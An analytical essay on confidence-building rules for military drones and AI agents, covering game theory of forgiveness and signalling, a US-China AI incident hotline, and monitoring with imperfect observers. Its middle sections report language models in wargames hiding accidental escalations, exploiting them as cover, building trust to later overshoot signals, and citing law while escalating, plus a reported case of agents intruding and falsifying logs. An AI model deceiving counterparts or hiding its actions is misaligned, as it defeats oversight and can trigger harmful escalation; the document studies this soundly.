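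A collision over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 exposed a gap in how the oldest of these agreements covers drones. A Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Reaper drone, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone crashed in international waters. Shugart argues that the fighter's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

A rule that covered the drone would probably not have prevented the collision. CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have, because nothing stops a state that wants to break an agreement. A shared rule is most useful when neither side wants a collision, and the manoeuvres over the Black Sea do not look like a misunderstanding about right of way. The rule could still have helped afterwards, because the United States could have complained about a specific breach instead of general recklessness.

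### Proposals for craft without crews

The defence analyst Lauren Kahn has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would apply the same combination of conduct rules and regular contact between militaries to craft that act without a human operator. The regular contact may be the more valuable half, because new software can change how a drone behaves overnight, and rules based on last year's encounters would soon need revision. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) had earlier warned that the limits of machine learning could raise the risk of inadvertent conflict.

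The 2024 CNAS study recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft and radio frequencies for communicating with crewed ships and aircraft. Under its proposals, neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors, interfere with its control links, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. CNAS also proposes zones closed to armed uncrewed craft and a way to indicate that a craft is out of control. It prefers rules about things the other side can observe, such as position, lights and broadcasts, because outsiders can't check the rules of engagement programmed into a drone.

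The lost-control indicator has a precedent at sea, where a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other. If the first drone had lost its link and flown towards the second, a similar signal could have shown the second that this was a fault and not an attack. The signal works only if the fault has not disabled it. A state could also misuse it by sending a drone across the line on purpose and claiming that the drone was out of control. An agreement could discourage this by requiring any craft that gives the signal to follow a fixed path home, or by making the owner liable for what the craft does.

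Exclusion zones would be harder to agree on. Shugart thinks neither side is likely to accept permanent restrictions on specific areas, and suggests that militaries instead announce zones when tensions rise. But by then, each side may want its armed drones in those areas. CNAS's recommendations also let either side exempt its uncrewed craft at any time from every rule except the nuclear ban. This makes the package easier to sign but less dependable. An announced exemption would at least warn others to avoid those craft.

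### The tabletop exercise and the case for going first

To test the options, Shugart developed a tabletop exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that they invited experts to play out a crisis set six years ahead. Founders Pledge, a charity that had given CNAS $100,000 for the project, describes what seems to be the same event in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. It lists experts from AI companies, governments and militaries among the participants. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed craft that day than in all the time before.

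The exercise suggested that both sides might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis, partly because uncrewed craft can put pressure on an opponent without killing anyone. CNAS describes such craft as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, between a protest and an attack on a crewed ship. A government can shoot down a drone to show resolve, and the other government can accept the loss. The American response to the Black Sea collision fits this pattern.

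This finding complicates the proposals. If a new agreement gave drones the same protection as crewed aircraft, it would remove the half-rung that attacking a drone provides, and a state determined to act might choose something more dangerous. Without that protection, there would be more collisions and shootings, each with some chance of escalating. The half-rung also depends on both sides treating the loss of a drone as minor, which would be much harder if the drone had orders to return fire or a nearby crew mistook it for a crewed aircraft. A single exercise cannot settle how often this would happen, particularly since the players faced no real losses.

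CNAS responds that the measures should be used in ordinary times, to make such a crisis less likely. It recommends that the United States begin by declaring unilaterally that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, in coordination with allies that have adopted the 2014 code. The United States would then negotiate with China, starting with small amendments. CNAS argues that whoever first defines a problem tends to shape the rules for it, and that early adopters can put pressure on those who stay out. Shugart concedes that China might instead become more suspicious of a code the United States had written.

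Whether it makes sense for a state to adopt a rule first depends on how much it would lose if the other side ignored the rule. A drone that shows standard lights, broadcasts its position on routine flights and keeps its targeting radar off is easier to interpret, and its owner gives up little. A state that withdrew its armed drones from half the strait while its neighbour's stayed would give up a good deal. The signals therefore suit a unilateral declaration, but exclusion zones probably need both sides to take part.

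### How well states have kept such rules

The Incidents at Sea agreement is among the more successful of its kind. According to CNAS, it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies. But Soviet warships still deliberately shouldered American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the signing. Chinese warships have also come dangerously close to American ones several times, in breach of the collision regulations and despite the 2014 memorandum.

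The agreements between India and China to limit weapons and troops along their disputed border have a worse record. They did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, and cooperation has since broken down, with both sides regularly violating the terms. But the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down by restricting firearms at the border. If so, a rule about weapons still limited the damage after the rules meant to prevent a confrontation had failed. Similarly, a ban on drones carrying missiles over a strait might outlast an agreement to keep the drones apart.

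CNAS warns that violating one rule can weaken compliance with the rest of an agreement, and that in a crisis a state may treat a breach as grounds for escalating. A close pass is already alarming, and a rule about distance makes it a broken promise as well. An agreement that states often break could therefore raise the loop gain it was supposed to lower, which is a reason to leave out rules that neither side expects to keep.

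Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade and are now trying to write general rules for them, though the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Even if the talks produce a strict text on which weapons states may use, it could leave gaps in the encounter rules, such as which of two patrol drones should turn away.

### Do language models follow written norms?

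A language-model agent can read a code of conduct written in ordinary words, so nobody has to turn a term like "well clear" into a formula. But its owner needs to know whether the agent will follow the code.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a five-round simulation of the dispute over Greenland. In each round, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation, including military posturing and economic pressure. In the English games, players escalated in 10.7% of moves under a neutral prompt, 28.6% under a prompt that emphasised possible American coercion, and 10.9% under one that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

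Adl and Williams conclude that the legal framing strongly reduces escalation, but it does so only compared with the coercion prompt. The rate under the neutral prompt was almost the same as under the legal one. The figures also come from separate games, so they do not show what a model does when it reads a norm and has a reason to break it. Adl and Williams ran games with a mixed prompt, but they do not list an escalation rate for those games alongside the other three.

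When Adl and Williams checked their data, they labelled 317 of the 2,572 English games as the output of a mock program that stood in for the models. Their count of English moves is large enough to include those games. They treat the Danish and Chinese results as exploratory because none of those games was clearly real. The jump under the coercion prompt is probably too large for the mock games to explain, and all eight models moved in the same direction, though Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. The evidence that the law restrained the models is much weaker.

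An agent might cite a norm without following it. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States under the coercion prompt, justified its moves in legal and institutional language, with few detectable lies, while reaching the highest escalation score in a selection of 120 games. This is one hand-picked case, but like the Wikipedia bot's "rescued" references, it is evidence against relying on an agent's own explanations.

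In the prompt-language experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt contained no norm and did not mention morality or civilians. When the state was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When the state would otherwise lose, the language hardly mattered, with launches in 97% of English runs and 90% of Japanese ones.

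The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In a follow-up on the first of these situations, Sonnet was given the same English prompt and launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it often brought up the human cost without being asked. A Claude model had translated the prompts, which might have affected the results, but Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese. Gemini launched in 53% of runs in English and in every run in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

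These results matter for rules of encounter because states usually sign such rules in more than one language. If each side's agent reads its own version, the two could treat the same clause differently even when the translation is perfect. Neither experiment tested this or gave the models a definite rule to obey, such as a minimum distance. In a market experiment that relied on written rules in the prompt, the rules failed to restrain the agents. An owner would be safer putting minimum distances and bans on particular equipment into a filter outside the model. Navies already communicate between craft using short coded signals that mean the same thing in every language, and two programs could exchange those without either model having to interpret a sentence.

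## Signals, accidents and unverified reports

Short coded signals make messages clearer, but a drone can still misread what another drone does. Suppose the two drones over the strait follow a rule that game theorists call tit for tat. Each drone keeps its distance if the other did so last time, and presses in close if the other pressed in close. They stay apart for months, until a sensor fault makes the second drone record a close pass that never happened.

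| Encounter | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps away | Keeps away, but records a close pass by the first |
| 2 | Keeps away | Presses in |
| 3 | Presses in | Keeps away |
| 4 | Keeps away | Presses in |
| 5 | Presses in | Keeps away |

From the third encounter on, every close pass is a response to a real earlier one. The first owner's log shows an unprovoked approach in encounter 2, and the second owner's log shows one in encounter 1, so each owner has a record of the other starting it. The loop gain is exactly 1, so the exchange continues without escalating.

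The usual way to measure the loss is with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by pressing in, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both press in than if both keep away. In the standard version, each side gets 3 points when both keep away and 1 when both press in. If only one presses in, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. During the quarrel the drones take turns pressing in, so each averages 2.5 points per encounter instead of 3. A second misreading may end the quarrel, or may leave both drones pressing in every time for 1 point each.

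Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat deteriorates badly at any error rate above zero, so better sensors only delay the decline. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common and each side averages 2.25 points per round, the same as if both tossed coins.

### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, with a drone sometimes keeping away even after the other has pressed in. If it did this every time, the other drone would take advantage of it, so the owner needs to know how often it can safely do this.

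Let q be the probability of forgiving a close pass. Call the four payoffs T (5, for pressing in on a drone that keeps away), R (3, when both keep away), P (1, when both press) and S (0, for keeping away while the other presses). An opponent that presses once and then behaves gains T − R, or 2 points, straight away. At the next encounter it gets S instead of R unless the other side forgives it, so it loses an average of 3(1 − q). Pressing once does not pay as long as that loss is at least 2, which means q can be no more than one third. An opponent that presses every time averages 1 + 4q, which stays at or below 3 as long as q is no more than one half. The safe rate is the lower of the two limits:

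q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)] = min[1/3, 1/2] = 1/3

*Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) recounts how Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same figure by simulation in 1992. They had 100 error-prone strategies compete, with the successful ones becoming more common. In most runs, the strategies closest to constant defection (always pressing in) took over. When the starting pool contained a strategy very close to tit for tat, that strategy wiped out the exploiters and then lost ground to one that forgave about a third of the time, and evolution stopped there.

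A drone that forgives a third of close passes has a multiplier of two thirds. If both drones forgive at this rate, the loop gain is four ninths, and one misreading leads to two real close passes on average. The next table compares other forgiveness rates. Its last column gives the most an opponent could earn per encounter by cheating every time or every other time, if no moves went wrong.

| Share of close passes forgiven | Close passes after one misreading | Payoff per encounter if 1% of moves go wrong | Best payoff from cheating |
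|---|---|---|---|
| None | No end until another error | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| A tenth | 9 | 2.91 | 2.65 |
| A third | 2 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Half | 1 | 2.98 | 3.25 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.67 |

An honest opponent earns 3, so an opponent gains by cheating once a drone forgives more than a third of close passes. If the drone forgives half of them, an opponent that presses in every other time earns 3.25 and leaves the forgiving side with 2. Forgiving only a tenth recovers most of the payoff lost to errors, so an owner who is unsure of the payoffs can stay well below a third and lose very little.

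The safe rate depends heavily on the payoffs. It would be zero if pressing in on a passive drone earned 6 instead of 5, and three quarters if mutual calm were worth 4 instead of 3. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, likewise found that the most forgiving strategies tend to do best under errors but are easier to exploit, and that a bigger incentive to cooperate makes them easier to protect. Grim's simulation favoured forgiving two thirds of the time, but his agents played only their neighbours on a grid and copied whichever neighbour did best, which rival states are unlikely to do. All these figures also assume that the same game continues indefinitely, so they would not apply if one unanswered approach could win the strait for good.

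Contrition is another way to handle errors. An agent that has pressed in by mistake accepts the retaliation and does not retaliate in turn. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a generous version of tit for tat works very well against players that have not adapted to errors, while a contrite version restores cooperation faster among players that have. But the agent has to know that the mistake was its own. Contrition can therefore work for a drone that a gust blows towards its neighbour, but not for the second drone over the strait, which believes that the first one pressed in.

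An agent can also learn the other side's habits and treat a single departure from them as an accident until it happens again. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes roughly this approach. It works well against an opponent that follows fixed rules. It would probably work less well against the language models in the nuclear benchmark, because they often gave different answers to the same question, which would make an accident hard to spot.

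### Cheap talk and costly signals

After the misreading, the first owner could radio that its drone had never approached. That would be true, but a state whose drone had approached would send the same message, since it would lose nothing by doing so and might calm the other side. If every kind of sender has a reason to say the same thing, the message carries no information and the receiver may as well ignore it. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

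A costly signal can separate peaceful senders from hostile ones only if it costs more than a hostile sender would gain from being believed, but no more than a peaceful sender would gain. A high cost alone is not enough, because a state planning a surprise attack may gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. If being believed is worth 6 to a peaceful state, which avoids an expensive alert, and 10 to a hostile one, which catches its neighbour unprepared, then a cost above 10 deters both.

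| Signal | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to a hostile state | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio message | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Payment into a joint fund | 8 | 8 | Only the hostile state |
| Flying without missiles | 2 | 12 | Only the peaceful state |

A neighbour that took the payment as proof of good faith would trust exactly the wrong state. Removing the missiles works as a signal because it would undermine an attack but hardly affect a patrol. The neighbour must also be able to see the empty racks. If it has to take the owner's word for them, the signal is again just a claim that any state could make.

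Cheap talk can still be useful. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each decide whether to buy new weapons without knowing how much the other wants them. In the model, nearly all leaders would prefer that neither side armed, but would arm if they expected the other to. A very small share would arm regardless.

That small share can make everybody arm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gains 0.1 by arming against an unarmed neighbour and loses 10.1 by staying unarmed against an armed one. Arming also has a private cost, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The 1% of leaders whose cost is below 0.1 arm whatever happens. Because of that 1% risk, leaders with costs up to 0.2 arm as well. The risk is now 2%, which leads those with costs up to 0.3 to arm, and so on until everyone has armed out of fear, even though any given neighbour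 had only a 1% chance of being a leader who would arm regardless.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from one to almost zero, provided that leaders who would always arm are rare enough. Before deciding whether to arm, each leader sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message. Fairly tough leaders care most about matching what the other side does, so they send the aggressive message, which makes the other side more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what it will do. Normal leaders and the very toughest send the conciliatory message. Because the fairly tough don't send it and the very toughest are rare, a conciliatory message almost always comes from a normal leader, and two normal leaders who exchange such messages can safely stay unarmed.

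Messages still fail to screen out the very toughest leaders. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler's government, which signed a treaty in 1935 limiting its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's and did not intend to respect it. The model also has an outcome in which both sides ignore messages, so messages work only if both sides already expect them to mean something.

Two further limits matter over the strait. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk cannot solve the problem if its source is an imperfect warning system, because a radar can still raise a false alarm when both sides have been sincere about their intentions. Their results also do not apply to decisions about starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage, as CNAS thinks it would in a missile war between the United States and China.

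### When an outsider talks

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds to a model of conflict between two leaders a third player who can only make a public statement. This provocateur lives in country A, knows how its leader leans, and wants that leader to act aggressively while country B backs down. In the model, the leaders do not ignore the provocateur, even though they know all this, which seems to give them every reason to do so.

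The provocateur speaks only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise stay peaceful but could turn aggressive out of fear. B's leader hears the statement, expects A to turn aggressive, and does so first. A's leader expects that reaction and turns aggressive too. Neither leader has to believe the provocateur, because each is reacting to what the other will do on hearing the statement. Silence also does harm, because B's leader infers from it that A's leader is not one of those frightened moderates and is therefore more likely to be a real hawk. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, even when A's leader is of the most hawkish type.

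Baliga and Sjöström suggest Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 and the militant attacks on India's parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008 as real cases. The attacks were violence, not just talk, so they fit the model only loosely. In the model, provocation works only when one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive, as with the two drones. When aggression makes the other side back off, a provocateur has no influence, but a pacifist can sway events.

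For autonomous agents, this means that checking who sent a message is a weak defence against provocation, since everyone in the model already knows who is speaking. The owners could program their agents to ignore statements from outsiders, but each would have to trust that the other had done the same.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne used a tournament to test how language models handle signals and accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven kinds of crisis.

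Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal only after the turn was over. A signal therefore couldn't coordinate that turn's moves, but it built or damaged the model's reputation for later turns.

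Payne also added accidents to the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the side that had the accident learned of it, so the opponent saw the escalation without being told it was accidental.

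Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%), on 46 turns in total. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but no model ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit their accidents. Claude reasoned that its accident could "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2 thought one of its own had opened a "madman" window, in which the opponent might believe it capable of anything. Models attributed their opponents' accidents to character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "consistent escalation bias".

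The two most extreme accidents happened to GPT-5.2. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in another, a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes that it described as controlled and strictly limited. The simulation turned both into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war on purpose, and it did so once.

Models did what they had signalled about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched its signals in 75% of cases, Claude in 72% and Gemini in 50%. Claude matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Payne reads this as building trust and then exploiting it. The escalation scale may exaggerate the shift. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal, and 50 points cover several steps among diplomatic and conventional moves but less than one step across most of the nuclear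 range. Overshooting by one step would therefore usually still count as a match at the bottom of the scale, but not near the top.

Reliable signals did not always prevent escalation, either. When Claude played Claude and GPT-5.2 played GPT-5.2, each side rated the other as highly credible. The Claude game reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack and ended in 7 turns, while the GPT-5.2 game ran all 40 turns without going beyond the announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

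Opponents seldom backed down after threats. They de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were threats, demonstrations or other moves short of using a weapon. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a short summary for general readers, gives 25% as the rate of de-escalation after battlefield nuclear strikes, but the full study puts that rate at 14% (4 of 28 cases). Opponents de-escalated after 27% of explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". To tell whether any of these moves had an effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

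No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, in about 7% of choices. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline, a set turn at which the side holding more territory would win. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of those without one.

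Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few to establish most of these patterns firmly, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. The roles were also scripted. One profile described a cautious leader anxious not to look weak, and the other described a cunning leader given to dramatic gestures. The cautious leader's intelligence briefing called his opponent unpredictable and dangerously tolerant of risk, which gave a model playing him good reason to take an accident for a deliberate provocation. Payne answers that models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. This is fair evidence that the script did not produce all of their behavior, but it may still have affected how they read accidents.

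The scoring probably mattered more. Territory went to whichever side had escalated further that turn, so an accidental escalation gained territory, and admitting to it brought no benefit. The silence of all three models may reflect these incentives more than any general trait of language models. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that the design of such games produces much of the escalation in them. Still, a real state might see the same advantage in keeping quiet if its drone had strayed into a better position.

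### "It was an accident"

If one of Payne's models had told its opponent that an attack was an accident, the opponent could not have verified the report, and a model that had attacked on purpose could have said the same thing to avoid retaliation. Agents that always accept this excuse let an opponent provoke them and apologise repeatedly, while agents that never accept it end up in the same endless quarrel as the two drones.

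Capping the number of accident claims each side can make would limit abuse. Suppose 1% of each side's moves go wrong, and each side agrees to accept up to three claims of accident in every hundred encounters without question. An honest state would need more than three in only about 2% of such sets of encounters. A dishonest state could press in three times without penalty and gain 6 points on top of the 300 that a hundred calm encounters bring, while the other side would lose 9. That loss may be tolerable if it avoids quarrels over sensor faults, but not where a single incident could sink a ship.

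An apology can also include a concession that is harder for a liar to make. If a drone strays across the line by accident, its owner loses little by recalling it at once and giving up the position it reached. A state that sent the drone across to gain that position would lose what it wanted. Paying for damage works less well, since a state may consider the position worth the money.

A fault report is also more believable if the owner makes it before the other side has noticed anything. Reporting early gives up the chance of going undetected, which an attacker would usually want to keep. But a state that expected its attack to be discovered within minutes anyway would lose almost nothing by reporting a fault first.

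### Checking before reacting

Engineers and governments have several ways to keep a false or mistaken report from setting off a response, and each deals with a different fault.

| Remedy | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Messages forged by outsiders | Errors and lies from the genuine sender |
| Corroboration before response | Errors in a single sensor or source | Errors that both sources share; the intention behind a real act |
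| Waiting period | Errors that come to light during the wait | Errors that nobody looks into |
| Hotline | Misunderstandings that the other side knows about and will admit | Lies, and incidents the sender has not noticed |

Authentication would not have helped in the conflict between the two drones, because nobody had forged a message. A shore radar that showed the first drone keeping its distance would have prevented the conflict, if the second drone had needed confirmation from the radar before retaliating. The accidents in Payne's games are harder to handle, because those escalations really happened and a second sensor would only have confirmed them. The opponent needed to know whether they were intentional.

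Records from inside the other side's system, such as the command its drone received just before it turned, could help with that. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the record after the drone made it, but an agent may write a false record in the first place. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

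A claim can help its receiver decide when to check, even if nobody believes it. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modelled a small country that keeps a larger one guessing about its weapons, and found that messages can trigger inspections when these are most valuable to the larger country. For the messages to stay honest, the tough ones that make an inspection more likely must also be associated with a greater risk that the small country is arming. An owner in the strait could likewise respond to an accident report by requesting the drone's records, and wait for them before forgiving or retaliating.

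Checking an alarm takes time, which the agent may not have. A drone closing at 40 metres per second covers 24 kilometres in ten minutes. An agent can safely delay a counterattack or a call for reinforcements, but not a turn to avoid a collision. It therefore needs an interim response that does no harm if the alarm proves false. Turning away while the owner checks meets this requirement, as long as the other side does not keep whatever it gains in the meantime.

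### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day in almost the same words but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

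Before the summit, negotiators had discussed a warning system that seems suited to cases like the drones over the strait. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, following Reuters, reported that each government would tell the other when one of its autonomous systems had done something that could look like an attack. Each would also warn of rogue AI agents detected anywhere in the world. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that when the channel was announced, neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. In mid-November the two countries were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

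Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more calls than Chan's, including more routine ones, which would give each side practice and a record of whether the other's reports turn out to be true. That record could matter in a crisis, though a player might also build trust on small matters in order to exploit it on a large one, as Payne's Claude illustrates.

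A government also cannot report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. Without such rules, an official might answer the hotline and truthfully deny knowing about an attack that a company's agents were carrying out. The denial would contradict the other side's evidence, and the call could do more harm than not calling.

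Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is much better suited to accidents, because both governments want the trouble to stop. The caller can pass on details that the other side can check for itself, such as which servers an agent entered, when, and how to shut it out. After a deliberate attack, the caller may mainly want to deny it. But the government receiving the call has to decide whether it is facing an accident or an attack, often before it has checked anything.

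Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before one arrives. That fits the 2004 model, in which messages calm an arms race only if both sides already expect them to mean something. Secrecy will get in the way, because the details that would make a report checkable, such as how an agent got in and what it was built to do, are often the ones a government or company least wants a rival to have. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

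Even with a well-run hotline, officials act far too slowly to keep up with agents that exchange a move every second. The hotline can help only if the agents have already paused when the call begins, so each government would need to build an automatic pause into its own systems and have some reason to think the other had done so too.

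## What a neutral observer can see

Each government could promise to build an automatic pause into its agents, but the other would have to take that promise on trust. A neutral observer that both accept might check part of it. A radar or a camera can pick up some of the evidence, but the rest is inside the owners' computers.

After an encounter over the strait, an observer would have to establish which craft acted, who owns it, what it did, in what order the two sides acted, and whether anyone broke a rule.

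| To establish | What an outsider can see | What takes access to software or logs |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | A radar track; the account an online agent used | Whether a program or a person was in control |
| Whose it is | Markings, a broadcast identity, the place it took off from | Who commands an unmarked craft or rents a server |
| What it did | Movements, radar and radio emissions, orders sent to a market | The commands the program gave and the sensor readings it had |
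| In what order | Events that the observer's own sensors time | Decisions made before anything was visible |
| Whether it broke a rule | Breaches of distances, zones and bans on emissions | Breaches of rules about intent or authorisation |

The order of events can be hard to establish from the owners' logs. In the quarrel that started with a misread sensor, each owner's log showed the other side starting it. If the two owners' clocks may differ by three seconds and their agents reply within one second, the timestamps also can't establish who moved first. An observer that times both drones with its own clock avoids this problem for the events it can detect. With software agents, the messages themselves can help show the order, because a reply that contains a copy of a message must have come after that message, whatever the clocks showed.

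Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot by watching agents interact. Eisen worked out both booksellers' pricing rules from a web page, because the two programs publicly changed their prices in response to each other day after day. Armed drones from rival states meet less often and can respond in more ways, so an outside observer would have far less evidence of the rules they follow.

### Two histories that look the same

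Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out exactly what a monitor with limited sight can prove. They describe a monitor by the histories it cannot rule out. Let r be what really happened, m(r) the set of histories that fit what the monitor saw, and N the set of histories that obey the rule. There are three possible findings:

- a violation, if no history in m(r) belongs to N
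- compliance, if every history in m(r) belongs to N
- no finding, if m(r) contains some histories that obey the rule and some that break it

Their example is a narrow stretch of road that two cars approach from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the car from the right goes first, and the two may never be on the narrow stretch together. Suppose a monitor can detect only whether the left car is ever past the narrow stretch while the right car is not. If that happens, somebody has certainly broken the rule. But the monitor cannot tell these two histories apart:

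| Step | Legal history | Illegal history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cars wait | Both cars wait |
| 2 | Right car on the narrow stretch, left car waits | Both cars on the narrow stretch |
| 3 | Right car past, left car waits | Both cars past |
| 4 | Right car past, left car on the narrow stretch | Both cars past |
| 5 | Both cars past | Both cars past |

The left car does not get past before the right one in either history, so the monitor has nothing to report, even though the cars nearly collided in the second.

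Several weak monitors combined can detect violations that each would miss alone. Bulling and colleagues describe three monitors, each of which checks one thing about the moment the left car enters: whether the right car was still waiting and stayed there, whether it was already on the narrow stretch and stayed there, or whether it entered at the same moment. If one monitor rules out its own kind of violation, the other two kinds are still possible. Together, the three monitors identify every violation and never flag a driver who obeyed the rule.

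A neutral party could therefore be useful over the strait without sensors of its own. If one state's radar covers the northern half and the other's covers the southern half, each state may be unable to prove a breach alone, but someone who holds both records might be able to. However, the proof assumes that no monitor ever rules out what really happened, and a noisy camera or a rival that submits a false record can do that. If one of the combined records is wrong, the neutral party may convict the innocent side.

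It is also hard to know in advance whether a set of monitors is good enough. Bulling and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large system. Standard methods for checking software have the same limitation and are still useful in practice.

If better sensors cost too much, the parties can change the rule instead. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, consider a road with a limit of 60 miles an hour and a camera that can detect only whether a car is doing more than 70. Their method finds the substitute rule that the available monitor can enforce fully and that misses as few breaches of the original as possible. With this camera, the strictest limit that never penalizes an innocent driver is 70.

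The same reasoning gives a margin for the strait. Suppose the drones must stay 500 metres apart and the observer's radar may be wrong by up to 100 metres. A reading of 450 metres doesn't prove a breach, because the true distance could be 550. Only a reading below 400 does. If the two states want to catch every approach closer than 500 metres, they have to write 700 into the agreement. Any drone within 500 metres then gives a reading below 600, which proves that it was within 700. The written distance has to exceed the one the states care about by twice the radar's maximum error.

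An observer can also work out some of what it missed. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives algorithms that reconstruct unseen actions from seen ones. If a radar shows a drone north of the line at noon and south of it ten minutes later, the drone crossed the line, even if nobody saw it cross. But the observer still can't tell whether the drone's own targeting radar was on at the time.

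### One record for both sides

An observer that saw no more than the two states already see would still be of some use, because both states could then look at the same record. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, uses a two-round game to show why a shared record matters.

In the first round, each side cooperates or cheats. Both get 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. In the second round, each side chooses "good" or "bad". Both get 3 if both choose good, 1 if both choose bad, and nothing if they choose differently. When each side can see what the other did, they can agree to cooperate and then to choose good if nobody has cheated and bad otherwise. A side that cheated would gain 1 point in the first round but get 2 fewer in the second, so neither cheats.

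Suppose each side gets only a private report about the other, the reports are occasionally wrong, and errors on the two sides are independent. Both have agreed to cooperate, and one side receives a report that the other cheated. If it believes the other is keeping to the agreement, the report must be an error. The report also reveals nothing about what the other side has seen, so the sensible response is to ignore it and keep cooperating. But the other side can predict this and cheat without being punished, so the agreement fails and both cheat in the first round.

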